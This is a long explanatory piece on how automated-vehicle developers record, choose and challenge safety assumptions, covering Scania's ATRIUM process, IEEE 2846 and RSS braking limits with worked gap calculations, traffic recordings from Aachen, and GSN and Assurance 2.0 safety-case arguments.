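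A domain expert works through ten groups of questions about the checks. The questions cover whether a driver would notice a fault from a noise or a jerk, what drivers test before setting off, which other subsystems the fault would affect, and how the automation could detect it instead. The architects receive the answers in a report, which they can use in ATRIUM.

The researchers tried the method on Scania's electronic brake system, which a supplier had developed, and narrowed the list in stages.

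| What the researchers set aside | Checks remaining |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | More than 700 |
| Faults in other parts of the vehicle | About 500 |
| Faults that light only a yellow lamp | About 330 |
| Brake-pedal faults, most trailer faults, and repeats of the same check at each wheel | 60 |
| Faults that existing tests can find at start-up | 40 |

The brake system could not handle the last 40 by itself, so each led to requirements on the driving system. One check in the specification, for example, detected weak brakes from the driver pressing the pedal harder and harder. A driving system could instead detect them by measuring the truck's speed from the surroundings, independently of the brakes, and comparing the result with the braking it had requested.

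A red lamp usually tells the driver to stop at once, while a yellow one indicates a fault that can wait. At the yellow-lamp stage, the researchers therefore assumed that yellow faults were harmless for the rest of the trip, provided that the truck could not start in automated mode until it had passed certain tests. But the lamp colours were chosen for a design with a driver. Someone may have chosen yellow precisely because a driver would notice if the fault got worse, and one of the method's questions covers this kind of influence. The researchers removed about 170 checks from the list at this stage. The architects responsible for brakes and vehicle dynamics answered the questions because the brake expert was unavailable, so it would be sensible for the brake expert to review those 170 checks later.

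The method also depends on how carefully someone wrote the specification. Mohan and colleagues give the example of headlights. Their control unit may have received little attention because a driver can cope without it for a while, but an automated truck's cameras may need the headlights at night.

Measurements from trouble codes could eventually replace some assumptions, because manufacturers already collect the codes from vehicles on the road. A count of how often a brake valve fails in service is better evidence than an architect's estimate. Mohan's work had not reached that stage by 2018. The codes also cover only faults that a check can detect, so a working camera covered in spray may not produce one.

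### What the links can and cannot reveal

ATRIUM's links are useful even before an assumption fails, because they show how many decisions depend on it. Uber's ATG built in a braking delay, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and reduced the crew to one person. All three decisions relied on an attentive operator. A list linking them to that assumption would have made it obvious that the assumption needed checking. The list would not have shown that the assumption was false, because the evidence for that was in ATG's disciplinary records.

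The process also prompts some kinds of assumptions better than others. Architects may record any kind, but they find most of them by going through the truck's parts and asking what happens if each one fails. A cyclist is not a part of the truck, so architects following this procedure have no reason to ask what a cyclist's raised arm means. The case study also covered failures only one at a time. The 80 combinations form 3,160 possible pairs, which explains the restriction, but the San Francisco power cut showed that one event can disable several safeguards together.

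The yes/no label is a more basic weakness. The assumption that a truck's side camera can see the area next to the truck is plainly invalid if spray blinds the camera 40% of the time, but it is unclear which label applies if the figure is 1%. Architects can partly solve this by writing a limit into the assumption, such as "spray blinds the camera for no more than 0.1% of operating time". The label then has a definite meaning, but a guess and the result of 1,000 hours of testing would both be labelled "valid".

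The evidence that ATRIUM works comes mostly from one company and from people who helped create the methodology. Mohan acknowledges that most of the experts consulted worked for Scania, and that confidentiality kept details of the case studies out of the publications, which makes the studies harder to repeat. To limit bias, the team had academics review work by industrial authors and vice versa. Mohan claims only that the methodology is good enough for its purpose. Adoption by a large truck maker supports that claim but does not show that trucks designed this way are safer.

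### Probabilities in place of a label

In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser replace the label with probabilities. They compare two designs for software that detects objects, estimates distances and divides a camera image into regions such as road and pavement. The three tasks share a neural network in one design and have separate networks in the other. They then use a Bayesian network to calculate how uncertainty in each task affects planning of the next manoeuvre.

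When the distance estimates had a high level of random disturbance, the probability of highly uncertain planning was about 10% lower with the separate networks than with the shared one. But the shared network did better once the probability that such disturbances made an estimate highly uncertain rose above about 0.7. An architect who had only a valid/invalid label for the assumption "distance estimates are reliable" could not have found this threshold.

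Serban and colleagues took many of their probabilities from test images. But in the design with separate networks, each uncertain task adds about a third to the probability of uncertain planning, which looks more like a choice than a measurement. A different choice might move the crossover. An invented probability can also look more trustworthy than an openly stated assumption, so a team should record where each number came from.

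BMW's approach separates the parts that need probabilities from those that don't. Werling and colleagues require engineers to identify every significant uncertainty in the safety concept and define it mathematically, as a "safety performance variable". In their example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the experts located the main uncertainties in the software that tracks objects for each sensor. Because the component that counts the votes for braking is simple, they assumed it works exactly as specified, an assumption that would be much harder to defend for a camera in the rain.

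Research papers often leave such assumptions out. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Only 8.5% of the categories they assigned concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about human behaviour were also uncommon, partly because they excluded research on how people interact with such systems.

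Their definition of an assumption would improve ATRIUM's lists. They accept only statements that could be true or false, which rules out "the environment behaves reasonably". One of their examples is a safety proof that holds if at most a stated number of measurements are missing from any run of a given length. For the truck's camera, an architect could write "spray hides no more than two frames in any ten". The camera expert could then measure this, and the software engineers would know what their program must tolerate.

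### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

If an architect forgets to link an assumption to a decision, the decision is not reopened when the assumption fails. *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (2026) notes that engineers in industry still trace the effects of changes mostly by hand. It proposes storing experts' knowledge of how design values and requirements relate. For example, a radar's range depends on the gain of its amplifier, so engineers changing the amplifier would use the stored relations to find every requirement that relies on the range.

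Language models can suggest some of the missing links. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) collected 1,060 written decisions from 36 software projects and tested whether models could find the earlier decisions that 60 of them depended on. They counted an earlier decision if reversing it would force a review of the later one, which is close to ATRIUM's rule for reopening a case.

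Two other language models had labelled 61 such dependencies, at least 16 of which the later document never mentioned. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the models the researchers had originally planned to test, found 85% of the dependencies and two thirds of the unmentioned ones. A simple word comparison found only two of the 16. About a third of the model's suggestions were wrong, but it made fewer than two suggestions per decision, so an engineer could check them all.

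The need may be smaller than it seems, at least in ordinary software. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three decisions that had remained in force after a decision they depended on was replaced, although they did not search every case. The technique is also limited to finding dependencies on earlier written decisions. This limit matters more for vehicles, because an assumption such as "following drivers will brake in time" may never have been anyone's decision.

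Many assumptions are also too minor for an architect to list, such as the one behind ATG's rule about an object's earlier positions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) automatically records the assumptions that a language model makes while it writes code, including routine ones too numerous for people to document. A reviewer would then have to find the dangerous entry among thousands of harmless ones.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that developers build assumptions into the training data as well as the architecture, and recommends using further data to check them. For example, the labels on the Munich recordings of cyclists follow local signalling rules. If an assumption fails the check, developers can either narrow the conditions in which the system operates or change the system. A company taking a recogniser trained on those recordings to the United States would have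 to keep it away from cyclists, which is hardly possible in a city, or train it on American signals.

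## IEEE 2846 and assumed limits on road users' behaviour

ATRIUM's part-by-part analysis of the truck gives architects little reason to ask how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, prompts that kind of question. It lists which limits on other road users' movements developers must take into account in common driving situations, but leaves the values to them.

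### What developers must state

The standard applies to safety-related models, the rules or formulas that represent safe driving in the vehicle's software or in a program that checks it. These models depend on assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

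The definition contains no numerical threshold, so two engineers can agree that a driver ahead brakes at 9 metres per second squared once in 50,000 kilometres and still disagree about whether a developer must allow for braking that hard.

To draw up the list, the working group considered each type of road user in each situation. It identified which aspects of the road user's movement could bring them closer to the automated vehicle and required a limit for each one. These are some of the results.

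| Situation | Limits the developer must consider |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | The hardest that road user will brake |
| Driving with another road user behind | That road user's greatest acceleration, gentlest braking and longest response time |
| Driving next to another road user | Greatest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Someone crossing the road | Greatest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
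| Junction with a blocked view | Greatest acceleration, hardest braking and fastest change of direction of anyone who might be hidden |

IEEE 2846 covers only movement, so its list of assumptions does not include a cyclist's hand signal. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the list is explicitly a minimum set, which regulators or manufacturers need to refine. The standard also does not specify how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions.

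When the standard appeared, IEEE knew of only two values that regulators had fixed. A German rule let developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and UN Regulation No. 157 treated a situation as an emergency if the system had to brake harder than 5 m/s².

IEEE's working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard and does not claim that following it makes a vehicle safe. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard also has no procedure for testing conformity and does not prescribe how the automated vehicle itself should behave. Two conforming vehicles can therefore collide. For example, a vehicle designed on the assumption that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared could hit a robotaxi that brakes at 9, even if both developers had stated their assumptions properly. Shinde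 and colleagues intend their measure of predictability to cover what people may reasonably expect of the automated vehicle itself.

The 2022 standard is still in force, with one amendment. According to IEEE's page on the standard (2022), Amendment 1 adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May 2026 that the amendment's approved draft was on sale and the formal version was due that summer. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives guidance on choosing values, checking them against a performance target and updating them as a situation develops. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

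### One number in the following-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model for computing safe gaps, shows how much a single value can matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the legal duty to take reasonable care. In its simplest case, one car follows another, and the gap must be large enough for the follower to stop in time if the car in front brakes suddenly:

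d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

- d is the smallest safe gap, from the front of the following car to the rear of the car ahead. A negative result counts as zero.
- v_r is the speed of the following (rear) car, and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the follower's response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the follower during that response time.
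- b_min is the gentlest braking the follower will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front.

The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop if it is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose one car is following another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower responds after 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 or more. It travels at most 15.4 metres before braking and 124 metres while braking, or about 139 metres in total. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 metres and the gap must be about 83 metres. If the developer assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6, its calculated stopping distance rises to 75 metres and the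 required gap falls to about 64 metres.

Changing the assumption about how hard the car ahead will brake shortens the required following distance by 19 metres. If the new assumption is wrong and that car brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that behaves as the formula allows will hit it at about 44 km/h. In practice, the follower would often brake harder than the 4 m/s² in the formula, and about 4.7 m/s² would avoid the collision, even after half a second of acceleration. The developer can measure its own car's brakes, so it can count on this reserve on a dry road, but the cautious figure of 4 m/s² was meant to cover days when the brakes or the road are worse than usual.

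Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that keeps the required distance, and brakes as prescribed once the distance becomes too small, will never rear-end the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof. Both proofs hold only if the front car never brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_max. A safety case can therefore contain a correct proof that relies on an untested value of b_max, and the proof may make readers less likely to question that value.

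Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine when an assumed limit on a car's braking could be wrong. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 metres per second squared (1 g), but some owners fit better tyres and brakes, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. They conclude that any particular limit may be true most of the time but not always.

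They also found a gap in the formula itself. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is not enough if the follower has better brakes. The follower could hit the other car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the other car's. Their corrected version also checks the moment when both cars have the same speed.

### Three hours of traffic in Aachen

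A developer can look for a value in recordings of real traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, did this for four of the standard's situations. They used the uniD dataset, which contains almost three hours of weekday drone footage of a street with a 50 km/h speed limit on a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The footage shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

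Their program treated each car in turn as the automated vehicle, found the moments that matched a situation, and recorded how everyone nearby moved. The largest value for each type of road user became the limit. The table gives a selection, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Situation and limit | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the car: sideways speed, m/s | 0.22 (4,416) | 0.00 (73) | 0.00 (92) | 0.31 (2,832) |
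| Ahead of the car: braking, m/s² | 0.95 (3) | 2.46 (132) | 1.94 (17) | 2.01 (328) |
| Behind the car: acceleration, m/s² | 0.90 (2) | 1.79 (130) | 2.15 (20) | 2.66 (352) |
| Crossing without a crosswalk: speed, m/s | 8.24 (1,464) | 13.13 (173) | – | – |
| Crossing without a crosswalk: braking, m/s² | 2.96 (1,464) | 4.54 (173) | – | – |

Behaviour varied a good deal with the situation, even on one street. Cyclists braked at up to 2.46 m/s² ahead of a car and up to 4.54 m/s² while crossing the road. This supports setting limits by situation, as the standard calls for. But the study reports only the extremes, so it is unclear whether the fastest pedestrian, at nearly 30 km/h, was one of many runners, a lone sprinter or a tracking error.

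Some of the limits would be dangerous if a vehicle used them. The limit on a cyclist's sideways speed is zero, so a car using it would assume that a cyclist alongside never moves towards it. Yet the same table in the study gives a limit of 0.66 metres for how far cyclists wander within their lane, which requires sideways movement. Certad and colleagues themselves warn that two or three pedestrians are too few to support a limit.

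The study's lowest value for braking by a vehicle behind the car was 0.0001 metres per second squared. At that rate a car travelling at 50 km/h would take more than 38 hours to stop. The figure is probably the smallest deceleration in the recordings, from a driver who was barely slowing down. A safety case for a truck that may brake without reason needs data on how hard following drivers brake when they have to, which requires footage of drivers in that situation. The study also leaves out response times, because the recordings don't contain the necessary information and other research covers them.

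A braking limit set at the maximum of a few hundred recorded cases will soon be exceeded in service. If the next vehicle ahead is no different from the 328 in the recordings, and the cases are independent, the chance that it brakes harder than all of them is 1 in 329. A robotaxi that follows 20 vehicles a day would meet one that exceeds the limit about every 16 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would meet about 60 a day. Most of these breaches would be harmless, but only because the gap happened to be large enough.

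### Values from other roads

Other sources give very different figures for braking. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun et al., 2025) cites one study in which non-emergency braking averaged 2.42 m/s² and occasionally reached 5.17 m/s². That average is higher than the hardest braking by a vehicle ahead in Aachen.

*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) takes limits of 4.4 for cars and 3.2 for trucks from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It also uses two sets of RSS values that researchers fitted to everyday driving, with limits of about 4.6 and 8.1 for the car ahead. Intel, which published a software library for RSS, starts from 8 in its *Parameter Discussion*, following a rule of thumb from German driving schools. It adds that modern cars can reach 12.

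In the example at 30 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, these values lead to the following gaps.

| Assumed hardest braking of the car ahead, m/s² | Origin of the value | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Largest value for vehicles in Aachen | 2 m |
| 4.4 | Cars on German motorways | 37 m |
| 4.6 | First set of fitted RSS values | 41 m |
| 8.1 | Second set of fitted RSS values | 84 m |
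| 10 | German rule | 94 m |
| 12 | Capability of modern cars | 102 m |
| No limit | The car ahead stops dead | 139 m |

The first row uses the correction by Koopman and colleagues because the original formula would allow a gap of zero. Nobody should apply a value from a city street to a motorway, but the corrected formula also gives a gap of only about two metres at 50 km/h, whereas a limit of 8 would require 25 metres.

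Values for pedestrians differ just as widely. In the literature that IEEE reviewed, average speeds at crossings ranged from 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, the fastest jaywalker in one study reached 4.6 m/s, and the highest figure for a running pedestrian was 12.4 m/s, about the peak speed of a world-record sprinter. Someone five metres from the car's path would reach it in about three seconds at an average crossing speed, about one second at 4.6 m/s, and 0.4 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car designed to allow for the highest speed from every pedestrian could hardly drive through a town.

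### Turning "reasonably foreseeable" into a rate

Most of this spread comes from people answering different questions. A fitted value may describe typical drivers, while 12 describes what a machine can do. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose to settle the question first. They work at the Dutch research organisation TNO and start from UN Regulation No. 157, which forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable without giving a figure for either word. They choose the limits so that:

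N × P(outside) = ε

Here N is how many times per hour a situation occurs, P(outside) is the share of those cases that fall outside the limits, and ε is the number of breaches per hour that the developer or regulator accepts.

De Gelder and Op den Camp describe an earlier method that sets limits to cover a fixed share of cases, such as 99%. If the car ahead brakes ten times an hour, its braking exceeds a 99% limit once every ten hours. To accept only one breach in 10,000 hours, the developer needs a limit that covers all but one in 100,000 braking events.

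No short recording contains that many events. One of their two techniques therefore uses only the values above a high threshold u and fits a curve to the way they thin out. In the simplest case, where the excess over the threshold follows an exponential curve with average s, the limit is:

x = u + s × ln(N × P(u) / ε)

P(u) is the share of cases above the threshold. Suppose that one braking event in 100 exceeds 4 metres per second squared, that the average excess is 0.5, and that there are again ten events an hour. The limit is then about 7.5 for one breach in 10,000 hours and about 9.8 for one in a million hours. In the example at 30 metres per second, making a breach 100 times rarer lengthens the gap from 79 to 93 metres.

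This is a much better basis for argument than the largest recorded value, because it attaches a failure rate to the limit. However, it extends the curve far beyond the data, and an error in the curve's shape could easily outweigh the precision of the formula. The curve also doesn't account for physical limits, so it can predict harder braking than any tyre could deliver.

The assumed limit also determines which accidents count against the vehicle. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sorts events by whether they are foreseeable and whether they are preventable. An accident that is both foreseeable and preventable indicates insufficient safety. The association wants developers to learn from accidents that were preventable but not foreseeable, but it excludes them from the evaluation, so a developer who chose a narrow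 foreseeable range would have fewer accidents counted against the vehicle. The association derives foreseeable ranges from traffic data, and its detailed example is a car cutting in on a Japanese expressway.

### What old recordings leave out

The people in the Aachen recordings were reacting to cars with human drivers. People may behave differently around a driverless car, for example by cutting in when it leaves a long gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related argument against relying on simulators. A simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one style of driving may be wrong about another, because the new style might include an odd manoeuvre that confuses people. The argument also applies to recordings, including those a developer might use to choose b_max.

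Brettin and colleagues tested one such manoeuvre on the same Aachen footage. They took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another and simulated the front vehicle suddenly braking to a halt, as a remotely driven car might after losing its connection. Both vehicles braked at 3.41 metres per second squared, much more gently than in an emergency stop.

| Following driver's response time | Share of simulated cases that ended in a collision |
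|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% |
| 1.5 s | 27% |
| 2.0 s | 49% |

When the front vehicle braked half as hard, the share at two seconds fell to 19%. With a second, more elaborate model of the following driver, the shares at two seconds were higher, at 73% and 35%. These are not crash rates, since many of the moments come from the same pair of vehicles and the simulation ignores how seldom a connection fails. But they show that the drivers in Aachen kept distances that were safe mainly because nobody in front braked hard. A vehicle that sometimes brakes for no visible reason would disrupt that pattern, and limits taken from the original footage would not account for the change.

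Developers can fill part of the gap by inventing scenarios. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, Waymo creates scenarios that its engineers consider foreseeable, even though they may not appear in its driving data. A company with vehicles on the road could also record how people behave around them and compare this with how people behave around ordinary cars on the same streets.

### The cost of caution

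A developer who chooses the most cautious values will produce a car that keeps a longer gap than many human drivers do. At 108 km/h, German drivers who follow the custom of leaving half the speedometer reading in metres keep a gap of 54 metres. If an automated car leaves 83 metres, other drivers will move into the space, and the car must slow down each time to restore the gap. Longer gaps also reduce road capacity. If every car were five metres long and kept the RSS distance at this speed, a lane could carry about 1,560 vehicles an hour with an assumed braking limit of 6 metres per second squared, but only about 1,230 with a limit of 8.

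People drive much closer to the car ahead than RSS permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) finds that when a car brakes on a motorway, the car behind breaches the RSS distance in nearly all recorded cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their values trade safety against usefulness. With no limit on b_max, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which rules out normal traffic. Intel had the same difficulty with sideways movement. Two cars in the middle of adjacent three-metre lanes have only half a metre each to spare, so a cautious limit would stop them from passing each other. To let traffic flow, Intel assumes that cars accelerate sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared. Vehicles in Aachen reached 1.18, so the assumption is false. This does not prove Intel's rule unsafe, because a brief acceleration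 of that size moves a car very little.

Using different values for different conditions would reduce the conflict. Koopman and colleagues divide the operational design domain into small parts, such as dry level road or an icy hill, each with its own limits. At 90 km/h, their required gaps range from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor ones, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost instantly. A single value would be far too high or too low for most of these conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies suggesting that values that match average drivers may be too lax in bad conditions and needlessly strict in good ones.

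The car must then recognise which conditions it is in, but an icy bridge may look no different from the dry road before it until the car brakes. *SafeCast* (2025) goes further and estimates the braking limits of surrounding vehicles from their recent movements. These estimates should work for predicting ordinary traffic but are doubtful as safety limits, because a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds has not shown how hard they can brake.

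### A number that others can dispute

Defenders of RSS reply that nobody can drive without such assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a driver who allowed for the worst everyone else could do would never leave the car park. Human drivers make such assumptions without stating them, so writing down a value adds no risk and lets others object to it. These defenders want regulators to set the values, and Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents RSS as a starting point for discussion among industry, regulators and the public. Intel describes its values as suggestions.

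Outsiders can check and correct an assumption once it is published. Anyone who reads the Aachen study can see that assuming a sideways speed of zero is wrong for cyclists, and can propose a better figure. Nobody outside Uber's ATG could challenge its assumption that an object's classification would stay stable, because the company had not published it.

People outside the company can correct an assumed value only if they can see it. IEEE 2846 includes no conformity assessment, so a developer can apparently follow it without disclosing its values. A regulator could ask for each value together with the conditions in which it applies and its expected rate of failure, for example "the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared on dry motorways, with one exception in 10,000 hours". University researchers could then use a few months of drone footage of motorways to check whether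 braking above this limit is more common than the developer claims.

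## Challenging assumptions in the argument and monitoring them in service

If drone footage shows that cars brake harder than a developer assumed, engineers must find out which parts of the safety case relied on the old limit. This is slow when the argument is a long text, so many developers draw it as a diagram, often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s.

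*Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols used in safety argument diagrams. A goal states a claim, a solution refers to evidence, and a context box gives the conditions in which a claim applies. An assumption is an oval marked A and holds an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the assumption ovals in a diagram list what the author has asserted without proof. Solutions can support only goals, so an author who wants to back up an assumption must first redraw it as a goal.

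An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the box it qualifies, and the author doesn't have to repeat it further down. Someone who reads only a lower part of a large diagram may not know about the assumption.

### A five-box argument

A developer might want to argue that drivers approaching from behind will avoid a driverless car that has stopped in its lane. A minimal diagram of this argument could have five boxes.

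| Box | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Following drivers will avoid the car when it has stopped in its lane |
| C1 | Context | City streets with a limit of 50 km/h, by day and night |
| G2 | Goal | The hazard lights flash throughout the stop and are visible from 100 metres behind |
| Sn1 | Solution | Light measurements and the log of 2,000 test stops |
| A1 | Assumption | Drivers who see the hazard lights realise that the car has stopped, and brake or steer clear in time |

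Solid-headed arrows, which mean "supported by", run from G1 down to G2 and from G2 to Sn1. Hollow-headed arrows, which mean "in the context of", run sideways from G1 to C1 and A1.

The evidence in this argument is good, but all of it is about lamps, and only assumption A1 connects it to the top claim, which is about people. Scania's ATRIUM process would also have recorded A1 and the design decisions that rely on it. The diagram additionally shows where A1 sits in the argument, so a reviewer can see that nothing supports it.

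A diagram can't fix a weak argument, as SCSC points out, and it can make one look better. An author who has not noticed A1 will draw four boxes, and the diagram will look tidier and more complete than one that includes A1.

### Attacking the argument before there are tests

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or inadequately supported. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim, an undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

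| Type | Defeater | How the team could look for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Drivers sometimes hit stationary cars whose hazard lights are flashing | Search crash records for such collisions on similar streets |
| Undermining | The team measured the lights on an empty road, but a van directly behind the car hides them from the next driver | Repeat the measurement with a van in between |
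| Undercutting | A driver may see the lights, think the car is double-parked and expect it to move | Compare how drivers approach a stopped car with and without the lights |

Writing these required no test results. The search of crash records can start before the car exists, and the measurement with a van needs only a prototype lamp. Only the comparison requires an experiment with drivers. If the measurement shows that the van matters, the architect can still move the lamps higher.

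GSN has an extension for challenging parts of an argument. A dashed arrow runs from the counter-argument or counter-evidence to the part it challenges, and a cross marks any defeated part. Reviewers can attach counter-evidence to an assumption, although the author cannot support it with evidence.

SCSC warns reviewers to challenge the element of the diagram that contains the error. In the double-parking case, the light measurements are correct, but the author draws the wrong inference from them. If the reviewer crosses out the measurements (Sn1) instead of the assumption (A1), somebody will measure the lamps again, get the same result and consider the matter settled.

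### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build their method around defeaters. They compare searching for defeaters in an argument to searching for hazards in a machine, and want teams to document the search for defeaters as carefully. A team can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the car or the argument so that it no longer applies, or record it as a residual doubt and knowingly accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, considers a safety case incomplete until the team has refuted or accepted every potential defeater.

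The method is stricter about assumptions than GSN. It requires each step to be deductive in the end, meaning the claim above must be true if everything below it is. Visible hazard lights do not guarantee that drivers avoid the car, so the author has to add a "side claim" that makes the step deductive. A1 could serve as that side claim, but it would then need evidence like any other claim.

Architects usually have no such evidence when they decide where the lamps go. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest that software insert a placeholder to show that something is missing. The team can continue working, and the placeholder stays in the diagram until somebody replaces it with a supported claim.

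They also ask whether a piece of evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite, the counterclaim. One of the measures they discuss is:

Weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the counterclaim is true. A weight near 1 means strong support, and 0 means none. The lamps would be just as bright if drivers ignored them, so the light measurements have a weight of 0 as evidence about drivers.

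A trial with people provides better evidence. Suppose 59 unsuspecting drivers approach the stopped car and all avoid it. If 99% of all drivers would avoid the car, this result has a probability of 55%. Under the counterclaim that only 90% would, the probability is 0.2%, and the weight of the evidence is 0.99. If the counterclaim is instead 97%, the probability is 17% and the weight falls to 0.54, even though three times as many drivers would fail to avoid the car as under the 99% claim.

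A team can therefore make its evidence look strong by comparing its claim with an unlikely counterclaim. It would be better for a reviewer to choose the counterclaim, and for it to be the smallest shortfall that would change a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rating the weight of evidence as low, medium or high instead of calculating it. The choice of counterclaim matters just as much with these ratings, but it is harder to see.

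### A template for self-driving cars

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to road vehicles. The team, from the University of Warwick and the British developer Wayve, built a template that divides the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" in three stages, to make sure that a safety case is complete.

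1. The developer splits the work into requirements, testing and operation after launch.
2. Standards then supply the steps within each phase. There are five for requirements, six for testing and four for operation.
3. For each of the 15 steps, the developer argues that the people, tools, materials, methods and working environment are suitable, and separately that somebody has checked each of these five.

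This gives at least 150 smaller arguments. Chen and colleagues made 15 spreadsheets to hold them and are planning software that will turn the spreadsheets into diagrams.

The template was tried on Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task, and three of the completed sheets were published. In one, the evidence that the testers are suitable is their CVs, checked against a list of required qualifications. In another, the evidence for monitoring after launch consists of documented techniques that have passed an audit.

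Chen and colleagues evaluated the template only with this worked example. It shows that a developer can fill in the template, and they conclude from it that the template improves completeness, efficiency and communication. But they did not compare the result with an existing safety case or have outsiders search it for gaps. The published sheets also contain no defeaters, even though they list the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the template would help anyone find a false belief.

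The template also has no clear place for a belief about following drivers. "People" means the developer's staff, and "environment" means mainly their organisation and working conditions, so other road users have no category of their own. A1 would have to enter through the requirements, which the template covers near the top with one side claim that they are complete and correct. That side claim would need more defeaters than any of the 150 arguments below it.

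### Who writes the defeaters

The people who made an assumption often write the defeaters for it too. A team that thinks hazard lights are self-explanatory will probably raise only a few mild objections to assumption A1. An assumption that nobody noticed won't appear in the argument at all, so nobody can write a defeater for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already thinks. But such reviews are usually infrequent and mostly happen late, when changes are expensive. One of their remedies is a "countercase", a complete argument that the system is unsafe. A colleague assigned to write one has a reason to look for what the others missed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops for finding defeaters. For A1, the developer could invite tow-truck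 drivers and traffic police, who have watched many motorists approach stopped cars.

Two separate groups can also give a rough idea of how many defeaters remain. If one group finds n₁, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one group finds 20 defeaters and the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. This calculation assumes that the groups search independently. If they had trained together and 14 of their defeaters were the same, the estimate would be about 21, which is also the number they had found. The list would look complete because both groups had missed the same defeaters, and correlated errors cause the same problem for a camera and a radar.

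### Generated edge cases

Software can also provide an outside challenge. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026), used language models to search for situations in which a robot fails. One model writes a scenario, a different model criticises it, and the first revises it. The researchers used two models because they had observed confirmation bias when a single model criticised its own work. A simulator then runs the scenario 50 times. If the robot fails often, the program requests similar scenarios; otherwise, it requests something new. The whole system runs on one laptop.

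The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The language models wrote 512 scenarios, and two random generators produced 512 each. The robot completed its task in about 80% of the runs with random scenarios. It succeeded less often and collided more often in the scenarios the models wrote. In one of the worst, with obstacles packed around the starting point, it had 144 collisions in 50 runs. Each scenario comes with a plain-language description, so engineers can group the failures by likely cause and add them to a safety case as counter-evidence.
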